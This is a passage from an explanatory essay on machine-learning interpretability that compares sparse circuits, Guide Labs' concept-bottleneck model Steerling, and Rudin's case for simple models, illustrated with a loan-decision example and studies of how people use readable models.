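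The replication set switched-off nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and his co-authors set them to their average activity. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes, a lot for such a simple task. Gao and his co-authors had written that their method measured faithfulness imperfectly and that full confidence would need a stricter test. Such a test could switch off many different subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, including subsets chosen to make the circuit fail, and require the circuit to work every time.

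The criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training itself. It matters least for the bracket counter, because the errors predicted from it also appeared in the full model. It matters more for the 16-fold difference in size, because that figure compares the smallest circuits a search could find and may not hold for the smallest faithful ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the problem by testing single weights in full models, each with a short rule for when it matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*". To score a rule, they removed the weight, put it back only where the rule holds, and computed

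recovery = 1 − (remaining rise in loss) / (rise in loss without the weight)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, but the rise is only 0.0001 if the weight stays active where the rule holds. The recovery is 0.9, because keeping the weight active there prevents 90% of the rise. A second test keeps the weight active only where the rule does not hold, and the recovery should then be low. A rule passed if the first recovery was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

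In the OpenAI model, 35% of the non-zero weights had a rule that passed on one new sample of text, and 15% had one that passed reliably on ten. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model of the same design, both trained on simple stories. The share of weights with a reliable rule was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one, which supports the view that sparse training itself makes networks more readable. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights handle numbers of one, two and three digits.

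But even in the sparse models, most of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes, and nearly all concern one word or its immediate neighbours. A rule such as "inside quoted text that is still open" never appeared, although the circuit for quotation marks depends on that kind of information.

### Bridges from a sparse model to an ordinary one

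A lender could not use such a model for loan decisions. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Computer chips work fastest on full blocks of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered among them. Gao and his co-authors have not kept sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

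They therefore tried to explain a finished dense model by training a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" between the two before every attention step and every MLP. One part of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. During training, they also ran text through mixtures of the two networks, with some layers from each, and rewarded the sparse model when a mixture predicted the same tokens as the dense model. This should make each sparse layer do the same work as its dense counterpart.

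In one test, the researchers gave both models text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In the other test, they changed a channel that is active on Python lines starting with words such as "while", which end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

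These tests are good evidence that the two channels correspond to something the dense model uses, because the researchers changed the dense model itself. But they picked both channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. A bridged sparse model also replaces the original, as a transcoder does, so it could produce the right outputs through a different computation. The researchers hope to train bridged models on narrow topics such as deception, which would take less computation than explaining everything a large model does.

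### Passing a prediction through named concepts

Guide Labs concentrated on making the last step of its network readable and gave up on the rest. Its model, Steerling-8B, is based on the concept bottleneck, a 2020 design for classifiers. A concept bottleneck that decides on loan applications, for example, would first estimate a few concepts people understand, such as "high debts" and "steady job", and then compute its decision from those estimates alone. An analyst could read the estimates and the weight each one has in the decision.

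A language model writes about everything, so it needs a far longer list of concepts. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs made the list largely with other language models:

1. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, write descriptive tags for each passage.
2. A program grouped the 14 million different tags by meaning and discarded incoherent groups. Mistral Small named the remaining groups, and near-duplicates were merged into one.
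3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting labels, and labelled about 11 billion passages of training text.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Most describe topics, about 80 describe tone, and 38 describe references to demographic groups, which would interest a regulator. Steerling also has 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which it learns without labels.

Steerling takes the list of numbers that its last layer produces, h, and splits it into three parts:

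h = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the activity of named concept i, between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is its direction. The u's and U's are the same for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The score for a token y is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights W_y, so it splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σᵢ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σⱼ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

With invented numbers, the score for "deny" might look like this:

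| Part | Activity | Effect at full activity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consumer debt" (named) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| "Stable employment" (named) | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| An unnamed concept | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Remainder | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The real model uses up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. An analyst can read their contributions without running the model again, and these always add up to the exact score, unlike the contributions in a LIME formula.

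The concepts and the remainder add up exactly to h because Guide Labs defines the remainder as whatever the concepts leave out. If the concepts described h badly, the sum would still be exact, but the remainder would be large. A developer could write the last step of any language model in this form. The original concept bottleneck had no remainder, so its decisions had to pass through the concepts. When Guide Labs removed the remainder from a test model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guide Labs therefore kept the remainder, but randomly drops parts of it during training to discourage the model from relying on it.

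### How much of a prediction do the names cover?

Guide Labs measures how much of each score comes from concepts:

(|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

Each term is the absolute value of that part's total contribution. In the table, the named concepts contribute 1.3 in total, the unnamed one 1.2 and the remainder 0.5, so the result is 2.5 / 3.0, or 83%. Steerling scored 87.6%, and a version trained further to follow instructions scored 89.3%.

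The paper's headline figure of nearly nine tenths combines named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction runs through concepts with names. In the table, named concepts account for only 43%. If they contributed 0.1 and the unnamed ones 2.4, the measure would still give 83%, though an analyst could read almost none of the prediction.

Guide Labs also trains the model to keep the named and unnamed concepts from carrying the same information, but this only partly works. Their measured overlap rose from 1.55 in the base model to 2.86 after training to follow instructions. If a bank suppressed a concept called "neighbourhoods" to stop it influencing loan decisions, an unnamed concept could still carry information about the neighbourhood, and the list of named contributions would not show it.

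### Does the name describe what the concept does?

Training rewards Steerling for activating a concept on passages that carry its label, but a concept that matches its label on most text may also carry other information, which is usually called leakage. The paper gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be correct, and so would a forecast of the effect of changing it, but its name would mislead readers of the explanation. In the loan case, "stable employment" might partly encode the applicant's sex, because men and women in the training text have different careers.

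Guide Labs reduces leakage by feeding the correct labels, instead of the model's own estimates, into the last step for part of the training. During that part, the model can't encode extra information in how active a named concept is. But no labels are available when people use the model, so later training gradually switches to the model's own estimates, which makes leakage possible again.

The labels also say little about individual words, because each applies to a whole passage. During training, the program combines the activities kₜ of a concept at the hidden tokens in a passage as

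1 − Πₜ(1 − kₜ)

If the concept's activity is 0.5 at one token and 0.8 at another, the combined activity is 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9. Any one very active token is enough to satisfy the reward, so labelling a passage "consumer debt" doesn't teach the model to activate the concept on the words about debt. The automatic labels are also only moderately good. Mistral Small rated how well they fitted new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

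Guide Labs did test the names on people. For each concept, it collected words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine people saw the words for 100 concepts, without the names, and described what the words had in common. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

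| Source of the name | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library catalogue | 2.08 |

Participants preferred the language model's names to those written by people, so the names are generally sensible. But the words came from passages that the labelling model had picked out, not from anything Steerling computed. The study shows that people would agree with the name "consumer debt" for a set of passages about debt, but not that Steerling's concept with that name responds to debt, or that the name helps anyone understand why Steerling wrote "deny".

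In a more direct test of the model, Guide Labs took a sample of named concepts, listed the tokens whose scores each concept's direction raises most, and had Mistral Small rate how well they matched the name. Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. The score was already 3.73 before the part of later training that rewards the model for producing words typical of a concept when someone adds that concept's direction to the activations, so this training inflated the result only slightly, if at all. A more serious concern is that Mistral Small wrote the tags, named the concepts and then judged the match, so any quirk in how it interprets a concept could go unnoticed.

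Adding a concept's direction to the activations also tests what the concept does, since it should make the model write about that subject. Before the special training, this worked well for many of 72 concepts, but about a third never became active, however strongly the researchers added the direction. After further training that included the special training, Mistral Small's average rating for how clearly the concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is evidence that many directions influence the subject of the text. Testing for leakage would also require changing an applicant's sex in otherwise identical files and checking whether "stable employment" changes.

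### The computation before the sum

Even if every name were accurate, the sum would explain only the last step. Steerling has 32 transformer layers before it, and these are as hard to read as any others. The table shows that "consumer debt" contributed 1.8 to "deny", but not why its activity was 0.9. The contribution would be 1.8 whether the layers computed that activity from the figure of 31,000 in the file or estimated debts from the applicant's postcode.

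The 38 labels for demographic groups have the same limitation. If none of them contributed to "deny", the regulator would know only that the last step did not use them directly. Race could still have influenced the decision in an earlier layer, by changing how active "consumer debt" became.

The last step may also give an explanation that is true but useless. By that point, the network's output is largely determined, and Guide Labs' concepts mostly describe what a text is about. The largest contribution to "deny" might therefore come from a concept such as "loan refusals", which describes the answer without giving the applicant the reason for it.

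Guide Labs uses a version of Integrated Gradients to connect an output to the input. Steerling's design helps here, because the model generates text by filling in blocks of 64 hidden tokens, rather than strictly from left to right, and learned to do so by predicting tokens hidden at random. Unlike the ordinary models in deletion tests, it was trained on billions of texts with missing words, so an analyst can hide "31,000" and get an answer that training prepared the model to give.

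She still has to interpret it carefully. Hiding the number marks the debts as unknown, not zero, so the model may respond as if they were typical. Integrated Gradients also uses points between a hidden token and the real one, and the model wasn't trained on such blends. The paper says that its kind of interpretability covers particular questions about an output and doesn't make every neuron and attention head understandable.

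### What the concepts cost in ability

If readable models were much weaker, few developers would build them. To test whether they are weaker, Guide Labs trained two kinds of model, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in hidden tokens, each with and without concepts. For each kind, it compared several sizes at four computing budgets and estimated how quickly prediction error falls as computation grows.

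For models that write from left to right, ten times the computation reduced the error by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them. For the other kind, it reduced the error by about 11% and 15%. Guide Labs concludes that concepts add a small amount of error that stays fixed as scale increases. It doesn't conclude that concepts speed up learning, because they take up a much larger share of the smallest models. In a model with ten million parameters in its main network, concepts account for 89% of all parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. The error therefore starts too high and seems to fall faster.

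The paper says these experiments cover a factor of 1,000 in computation, but the amounts of computation it lists for the comparison differ by a factor of only about 17 without concepts and 31 with them. Including Steerling makes the range much wider, but the paper doesn't compare Steerling with a model of the same size without concepts. The prediction from small models was fairly close, with an expected error of 2.61 and an actual one of 2.72. This makes it less likely that concepts add a lot of error at eight billion parameters, but it doesn't measure how much they add.

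The measures of readability also improved with more computation, including the share of the score that comes from concepts and the match between concepts and their names. In Steerling, both were slightly lower than projected from computation alone. These improvements are encouraging, but the measures have the gaps described above, so a higher score doesn't guarantee that people would understand the model better.

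Guide Labs trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens in total, and the main run took about three weeks on 320 graphics processors. Guide Labs then compared Steerling with open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on two sets of tests, one for base models and one for versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
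|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version scores about 11% below the average of the other six, close to the 10% that Guide Labs states. The instruction version, the kind a lender would use, scores about 26% below the average of its five competitors. Less computation could explain much of both gaps, and so could weaknesses in the training data, which at first contained little mathematics or code. The other models date from 2023 to 2025 and are far behind the best models of late 2026.

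Guide Labs designed the model, chose the measures and ran these tests itself. It also reports unfavorable results, including that some concepts failed to activate and that the model performed worse without the remainder.

### Other readable designs

Several smaller models are similar to Steerling. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Backpack language models, which give each word several "sense" vectors and build predictions from them. An analyst can inspect the senses, but they don't start with names. Another design, PRISM, forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. A lender could see which examples a prediction resembles, but the resemblance alone wouldn't give a reason for the prediction.

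Developers can also start from a program that people already understand. Tracr, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention as an example of readability by design, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. Whoever wrote the program knows what every part of the transformer does, so researchers can use it to check whether their methods for explaining models find the right answer. But nobody knows how to write a program that judges free-text loan applications as a language model does, which is why developers train language models.

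### Does a readable model have to be small?

Neither design supports the idea that fewer parameters make a model more readable. In the OpenAI experiments, readability depended on how many connections each neuron had. When the researchers widened a network but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller, because each neuron had fewer connections. The more readable network had more weights in total, but nearly all of them were zero.

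Steerling's extra parts become a smaller share of the model as it grows. With the same list of concepts, they would make up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models. So a bigger Steerling is practical, but its unexplained part would grow much faster than its explained part.

In both designs, the length of the explanation also depends on the task. Gao and his co-authors expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, even in the best case, and that people might need other AI systems to make sense of them. Steerling uses up to 160 concepts for each token, so a refusal letter of 200 tokens could involve 32,000 contributions. Guide Labs adds these up over each passage and shows the largest ones. The loan officer can read that list, but she has to trust that the thousands of contributions left off it don't change the reason.

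## When can a simple model replace the language model?

A lender who can't trust any explanation of his language model could let a readable model make the decision instead. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should do this wherever they can. Most of her examples use tabular data, so it's unclear how far the argument applies to text.

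### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of what the first one does. If it reproduced everything, the lender could use it instead of the original, and the original would have been readable all along. So an explanation of a model that is too complicated to read must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which applicants those are.

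A simple model can produce the same outputs as another model but compute them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in the data. The formula would then match the scores but misstate how COMPAS computes them.

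COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If the people entering them get 1% wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin's alternative is a list of rules short enough to apply from memory:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if he or she is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
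3. Otherwise, if there are more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS produced this list from Florida court records. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of wrong predictions) + λ × (number of rules)

and proves that no other list built from the same conditions has a lower one. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least half a percentage point.

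*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested such lists on defendants whom the program had not seen. The lists were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Neither figure is impressive, since always predicting that a defendant won't reoffend would be right 54% of the time. The lists may also have had an advantage, because they came from records of the same county as the test defendants. Rudin thinks COMPAS might be a readable formula that its owner keeps secret, so matching it doesn't show that a simple rule can match a complicated one. The better evidence is that the paper found no significant difference in accuracy between the rule lists and several more complicated methods, including random forests and boosted trees.

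Anyone who reads the list can see what to object to. The first rule predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record. A court could drop sex from the list, because a version using only age and prior offences is about as accurate. Readability didn't make the rules fair. Like COMPAS, they wrongly predicted arrest more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The likely reason is easy to see, because the rules use age and prior offences, and the Black defendants in these records were younger on average and had more prior offences.

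### Many models that are equally good

The court can drop sex because many different models fit the same records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

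F contains the models under consideration, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error, and θ is how much extra error the analyst will accept. If f* is wrong on 28% of the training data and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 29% of the data.

A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one whose predictions are within a distance δ of its own. If the set is large enough to include a complicated model and every model within δ of it, then it also includes the simple one. Each such region that fits in the set without overlapping the others adds at least one more simple model.

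According to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), the set of models nearly as good as the best is often large because outcomes are partly random. If 100 loan applicants have identical files and 70 of them will repay, no model can be right about more than 70, and a rule that approves them all already achieves this. A more complicated model can do better only on its training data, by memorising accidents such as who later fell ill. When analysts notice that their model does worse on new applicants, they restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which are nearly as good as the best.

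*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple models were about as accurate as complex ones on credit records from FICO. Boosted trees were right 72.3% of the time, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and logistic regression 73.1%. A single decision tree with seven end points reached about 72%. These results suggest that a scorecard might have done about as well as LightGBM in the LendingClub study, though the two datasets cover different kinds of loan.

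Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. When the researchers scrambled an outside estimate of each applicant's risk, the boosted trees' error rose by 18% and logistic regression's by 2%. When they scrambled the share of available credit in use, the boosted trees' error rose by 3% and logistic regression's by 23%. An applicant could therefore get a different main reason from each model, and both could be true. Even if a lender explains its model perfectly, the data may also support other reasons.

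### Where the argument stops working

The argument for simple models holds only when outcomes are noisy and a class of simple models comes close to the complicated ones. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that these conditions don't always hold. Whether a picture shows a chair isn't random, so a better model can get almost every picture right. She puts language in the same category, and grants that very complex networks dominate both image recognition and language.

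Even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) therefore reports a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms score about the same, a simple model will probably do as well. This can mislead if all the algorithms get the same poor description of the data. For example, several programs that use only word counts may score about the same and all miss what a language model picks up from word order.

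Whether a simple model can replace the language model seems to depend less on whether the input is text than on whether the text already contains the answer. In New York, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires from records that included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers. Boosting and other complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, because fires depend on much that isn't in the tickets. The project began in 2007, so it didn't test today's language models. A loan application can pose both kinds of problem. Even a careful reader of the applicant's letter can't be sure he will repay, but can tell whether it says his brother will guarantee the loan, and a language model is much better than a simple model at that second task.

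### Word counts against language models

The usual simple model for text counts words and short phrases, gives more weight to those that are rare in other texts (TF-IDF), and combines the weighted counts with logistic regression. *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) compares it with two language models, BERT (110 million parameters), which was trained further on each task, and GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), which was given only instructions. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) compares it with Claude Haiku 4.5, also without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

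| Task | Word counts | Fine-tuned BERT | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 84.9 | 98.0 | 39.6 (GPT-3) |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 75.9 | 87.5 | 82.7 (GPT-3) |
| Emotion in tweets | 89.2 | 93.6 | 45.1 (GPT-3) |
| Topic of news stories | 80.0 | not tested | 89.7 (Haiku 4.5) |
| Emotion in online comments | 31.3 | not tested | 38.7 (Haiku 4.5) |
| Credit risk, from records written out as text | 62.3 | not tested | 50.7 (Haiku 4.5) |

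The word-count models trailed BERT by 4 points on tweets and 13 points on financial news. The rule of thumb can fail, as it did on the financial news. BERT reached 98.0% there, even though two versions of the word-count model scored 85.0% and 84.9%, close enough to suggest that nothing better was possible. The GPT-3 figures are too old to be a good guide to current models. In the last three rows, the word-count models were each trained on only 400 examples and would probably improve with more.

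Other recent comparisons are closer. In *Baszta* (2026), which sorts Polish texts by type of harmful content, a word-count model scored 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a fine-tuned Polish language model scored 0.91. On texts from a different source, their scores fell to 0.46 and 0.50. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), word-count models beat a small fine-tuned network by 89.9% to 84.2% over six tasks, but each word-count model was trained on examples of its own task, while the network was trained on a general mixture that included no examples of one of the tasks.

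A small language model can often replace a large one. In *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026), a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, did about as well as the best set-ups with models of up to 70 billion parameters. Using a smaller model saves money, but the lender still can't read how it makes its decisions.

All these tasks have a fixed list of possible answers. A lender can use a readable model instead of a language model to score an application, but no readable model can write the refusal letter, summarise a long file, answer an open question about it or work as an agent that collects missing documents. In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) conclude that the classic readable models were not expressive enough for complex language tasks.

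### Using a language model only to build the simple one

Word-count models know nothing about phrases that were missing from their training data, and they see too few examples of the rare ones. In the tweets, 89% of the three-word phrases occurred only once. Singh and colleagues fill these gaps with a language model. Their Aug-GAM works as follows:

1. It splits each training text into short phrases, such as "not good".
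2. It runs each phrase separately through BERT, which turns it into a list of numbers, φ(phrase).
3. It adds up the lists for a text and fits a single set of weights w to predict the label.
4. It multiplies w by each phrase's list, which gives that phrase one fixed coefficient, and stores the coefficients in a dictionary.

To classify a new text, a program looks up its phrases and adds their coefficients. It no longer uses BERT, so the sum is the whole computation, not an approximation. "Not good" has its own coefficient, which avoids the misleading split between "not" and "good" that SHAP produces. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.6% on film reviews and from 84.9% to 92.8% on financial news, but it was still 4 to 6 points below fine-tuned BERT on every task. When Aug-GAM handled the half of the texts it was most confident about and BERT handled the rest, accuracy was on average only about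 half a point lower than with BERT alone.

The same researchers' Aug-Tree uses GPT-3 to generate phrases similar to those already in a decision tree, such as "poor" and "dull" for "not good", and keeps the ones that improve the split. The finished tree only checks whether a text contains the phrases.

A language model can also write the rules itself. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) show one a sample of labelled examples and ask for a single rule as a few lines of code. Their program, CLIPPER, tests the rule on all the training data and keeps it if it helps. It then gives more weight to the examples that the rules so far get wrong, and asks for another. A rule's vote is

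α = ½ log( (p + ε) / (q + ε) )

where p and q are the weights of the positive and negative examples it applies to, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A rule that covers 30% of the weight in positive examples and 5% in negative ones gets a vote of about 0.9.

On five spam and sentiment tasks with 750 training examples, CLIPPER was wrong 16.4% of the time and a conventional rule learner 26.0%, although both could use only the presence of words. The language model already knows which words tend to go with spam or praise. Its knowledge helps less on tables, where the conventional learner did better with 2,000 training examples, with an error rate of 21.3% against CLIPPER's 22.2%. CLIPPER's models for tables typically had about 5 to 14 rules, few enough for a loan officer to read. If the language model introduced a prejudice, such as a rule about particular postcodes, the officer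 could see it and remove it.

### When the language model stays to score the features

Some facts in a loan file can only be found by reading the text. In the system that Butler and colleagues built, Claude Haiku 4.5 answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text, and a logistic regression uses the answers to make the decision. The language model also drafts the questions, reviews the cases that the regression gets wrong, and replaces the questions that don't help.

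A version with three questions and invented weights shows how such a system would treat the refused applicant, who earns 48,000 and owes 31,000.

| Question | Answer | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the debts more than half the yearly income? | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Is the employment unstable? | Yes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Has he missed a payment in the past year? | No | 2.0 | 0 |
| Starting value | | | −2.0 |
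| Total | | | 0.7 |

The estimated chance of default is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or 67%, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%. If the answer about employment were "no", the total would be −0.5 and the chance of default 38%, so the lender would approve the loan.

The decision depended on the answer "unstable", and the formula doesn't show how the language model arrived at it, just as Steerling's sum doesn't show where a concept's activity came from. The answer may have been based on the applicant's two jobs in eighteen months, or on a first name that suggests the applicant is young. Butler and colleagues warn that faulty answers can corrupt transparent logic, and recommend testing the answers' accuracy separately.

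*IDEA* (2026) gives some evidence that the formula is not the weak part. Replacing a similar logistic formula with a small neural network raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on average, which could be chance. The paper attributes the remaining errors to how the system models the links between factors and converts the language model's verbal judgements into numbers.

Still, an opaque answer about employment is easier to challenge than an opaque decision about the whole loan. The applicant can dispute "unstable employment" by sending a contract, and a loan officer can correct the answer and recompute the result in a minute. The lender can also use an ordinary program for questions that don't need a language model, such as dividing 31,000 by 48,000, so that the applicant's name can't influence the answer.

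For the credit task, Butler and colleagues used FICO's home-equity records, written out as text. Asked directly, Haiku 4.5 called 81% of applicants risky when only half were, and was right 50.7% of the time. With the ten questions and the formula, accuracy rose to 69.0%. But many of the questions were simple thresholds, such as whether the applicant was using more than 40% of their available credit. The seven-leaf tree, which Rudin and colleagues fitted directly to the numbers in this dataset, was right about 72% of the time without a language model. The comparison is rough because Butler and colleagues trained on only 400 records, but it gives a lender no reason to use a language model to turn tabular data into inputs for a formula.

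The results on real text were mixed. The ten questions scored 41.0% on emotions in online comments, slightly above Haiku's 38.7%, though with 100 test comments at a time the difference could be luck. Ten yes-or-no answers leave out much of a news story's content, and on news topics the questions scored 81.3%, against 89.7% for Haiku alone.

### Do the replies to Rudin succeed?

People who defend post hoc explanations can answer that an approximate one is often good enough, which is true for a developer. LIME didn't need to be right about every post to reveal that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. Rudin concedes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have revealed that a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", a label for the type of equipment.

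Rudin's argument also doesn't apply to explanations that don't imitate the model. For example, "You would have been approved with debts of 20,000" is a claim about one changed application, which the lender can test. Rudin replies that such statements generally aren't enough for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change that reverses the result differs from person to person, and knowing it doesn't help a loan officer weigh a fact that isn't in the file, such as a new job offer. Her objection applies to anyone who offers the statement as a full account of the decision, but the statement can still be true, and it may be all the applicant needs.

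Another reply is that the "simple" models aren't readable either. This is a good objection to much of the evidence from text. The word-count model in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) has 20,000 features, and the tweets in Singh's study contain 201,404 different three-word phrases. The models in *Sirius-Tiamat* and *Baszta* also count fragments of a few letters, and a fragment such as "ebt" does little to explain a refusal. *Rule Forest* (2025) has a language model write yes-or-no questions for predicting the success of start-ups, and one reason it gives is that experts can't read TF-IDF features directly. Rudin herself has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, and few of the accurate text classifiers are that small.

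Even a long formula is easier to check than a neural network. A text of 40 words contains at most 117 phrases of one to three words, so an analyst can list every term that affected a decision, and those terms add up exactly to the model's score. She can therefore explain a single refusal without approximation, even though she can't survey the whole model.

The most serious reply is that the person affected may care more about a correct decision than a readable one. How strong this reply is depends on the task. Where outcomes are noisy, as with loans, the readable models lost little or no accuracy, so an applicant would gain little or nothing from an opaque one. On financial news, Aug-GAM made 7.2 mistakes per hundred texts and BERT made 2.0. If the texts described symptoms and the model had to pick out emergencies, many patients would reasonably choose the model with fewer mistakes and accept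 a poorer explanation.

Rudin answers that comparing models by their accuracy on a fixed dataset is a mistake, because people who can understand a model find and correct errors in the data. In her work on New York's power grid, switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, while correcting the data improved it significantly. This is her own account of one project. Its data were unusually messy, with some records dating from the 1890s, so a lender with clean records might gain much less.

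Average accuracy is also a poor guide to a model's decision on any one applicant. Two models that are each right 72% of the time can reject different people, so the seven-leaf tree might have approved someone the neural network rejects. Rudin has proposed that anyone who introduces an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The lender would then have to test the tree before claiming to need the network.

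## Do people understand and decide better with simpler models?

Rudin's case for readable models depends partly on what people do with them, such as noticing mistakes. A loan officer who gets a scorecard in place of a language model's estimate may feel that she understands it, predict what score it will give the next applicant, notice when that score is wrong, and make better lending decisions. When researchers measured these four benefits separately, a simple model clearly helped only with prediction. Lay people became better at predicting the model's output, provided they could see its formula and the formula was very short.

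These outcomes also differ from faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness and plausibility. For example, a loan officer may use a scorecard badly even though the scorecard is a perfectly faithful account of itself.

### Guessing the price of an apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants used a model to help them estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

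The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The two-feature formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature formula kept these numbers and added terms for features such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, with one exception. Everyone saw the same apartments. A fifth group had no model, but the other four saw almost the same predictions, so any difference among those four came from how the researchers presented the model.

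In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × 350,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however small the apartment is.

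People who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions. The test statistics correspond to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave a gap of about 1.0. But people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing, worse even than those who saw no formula.

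Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. The table uses figures from the published version of the paper to show how far people's own estimates were from the real prices of the ten ordinary apartments.

| What people saw | Average error, New York prices | Average error, reduced prices |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | $233,000 | $22,000 |
| Two features, formula hidden | $232,000 | $23,000 |
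| Eight features, formula visible | $248,000 | $26,000 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | $234,000 | $23,000 |
| No model | $331,000 | $31,000 |

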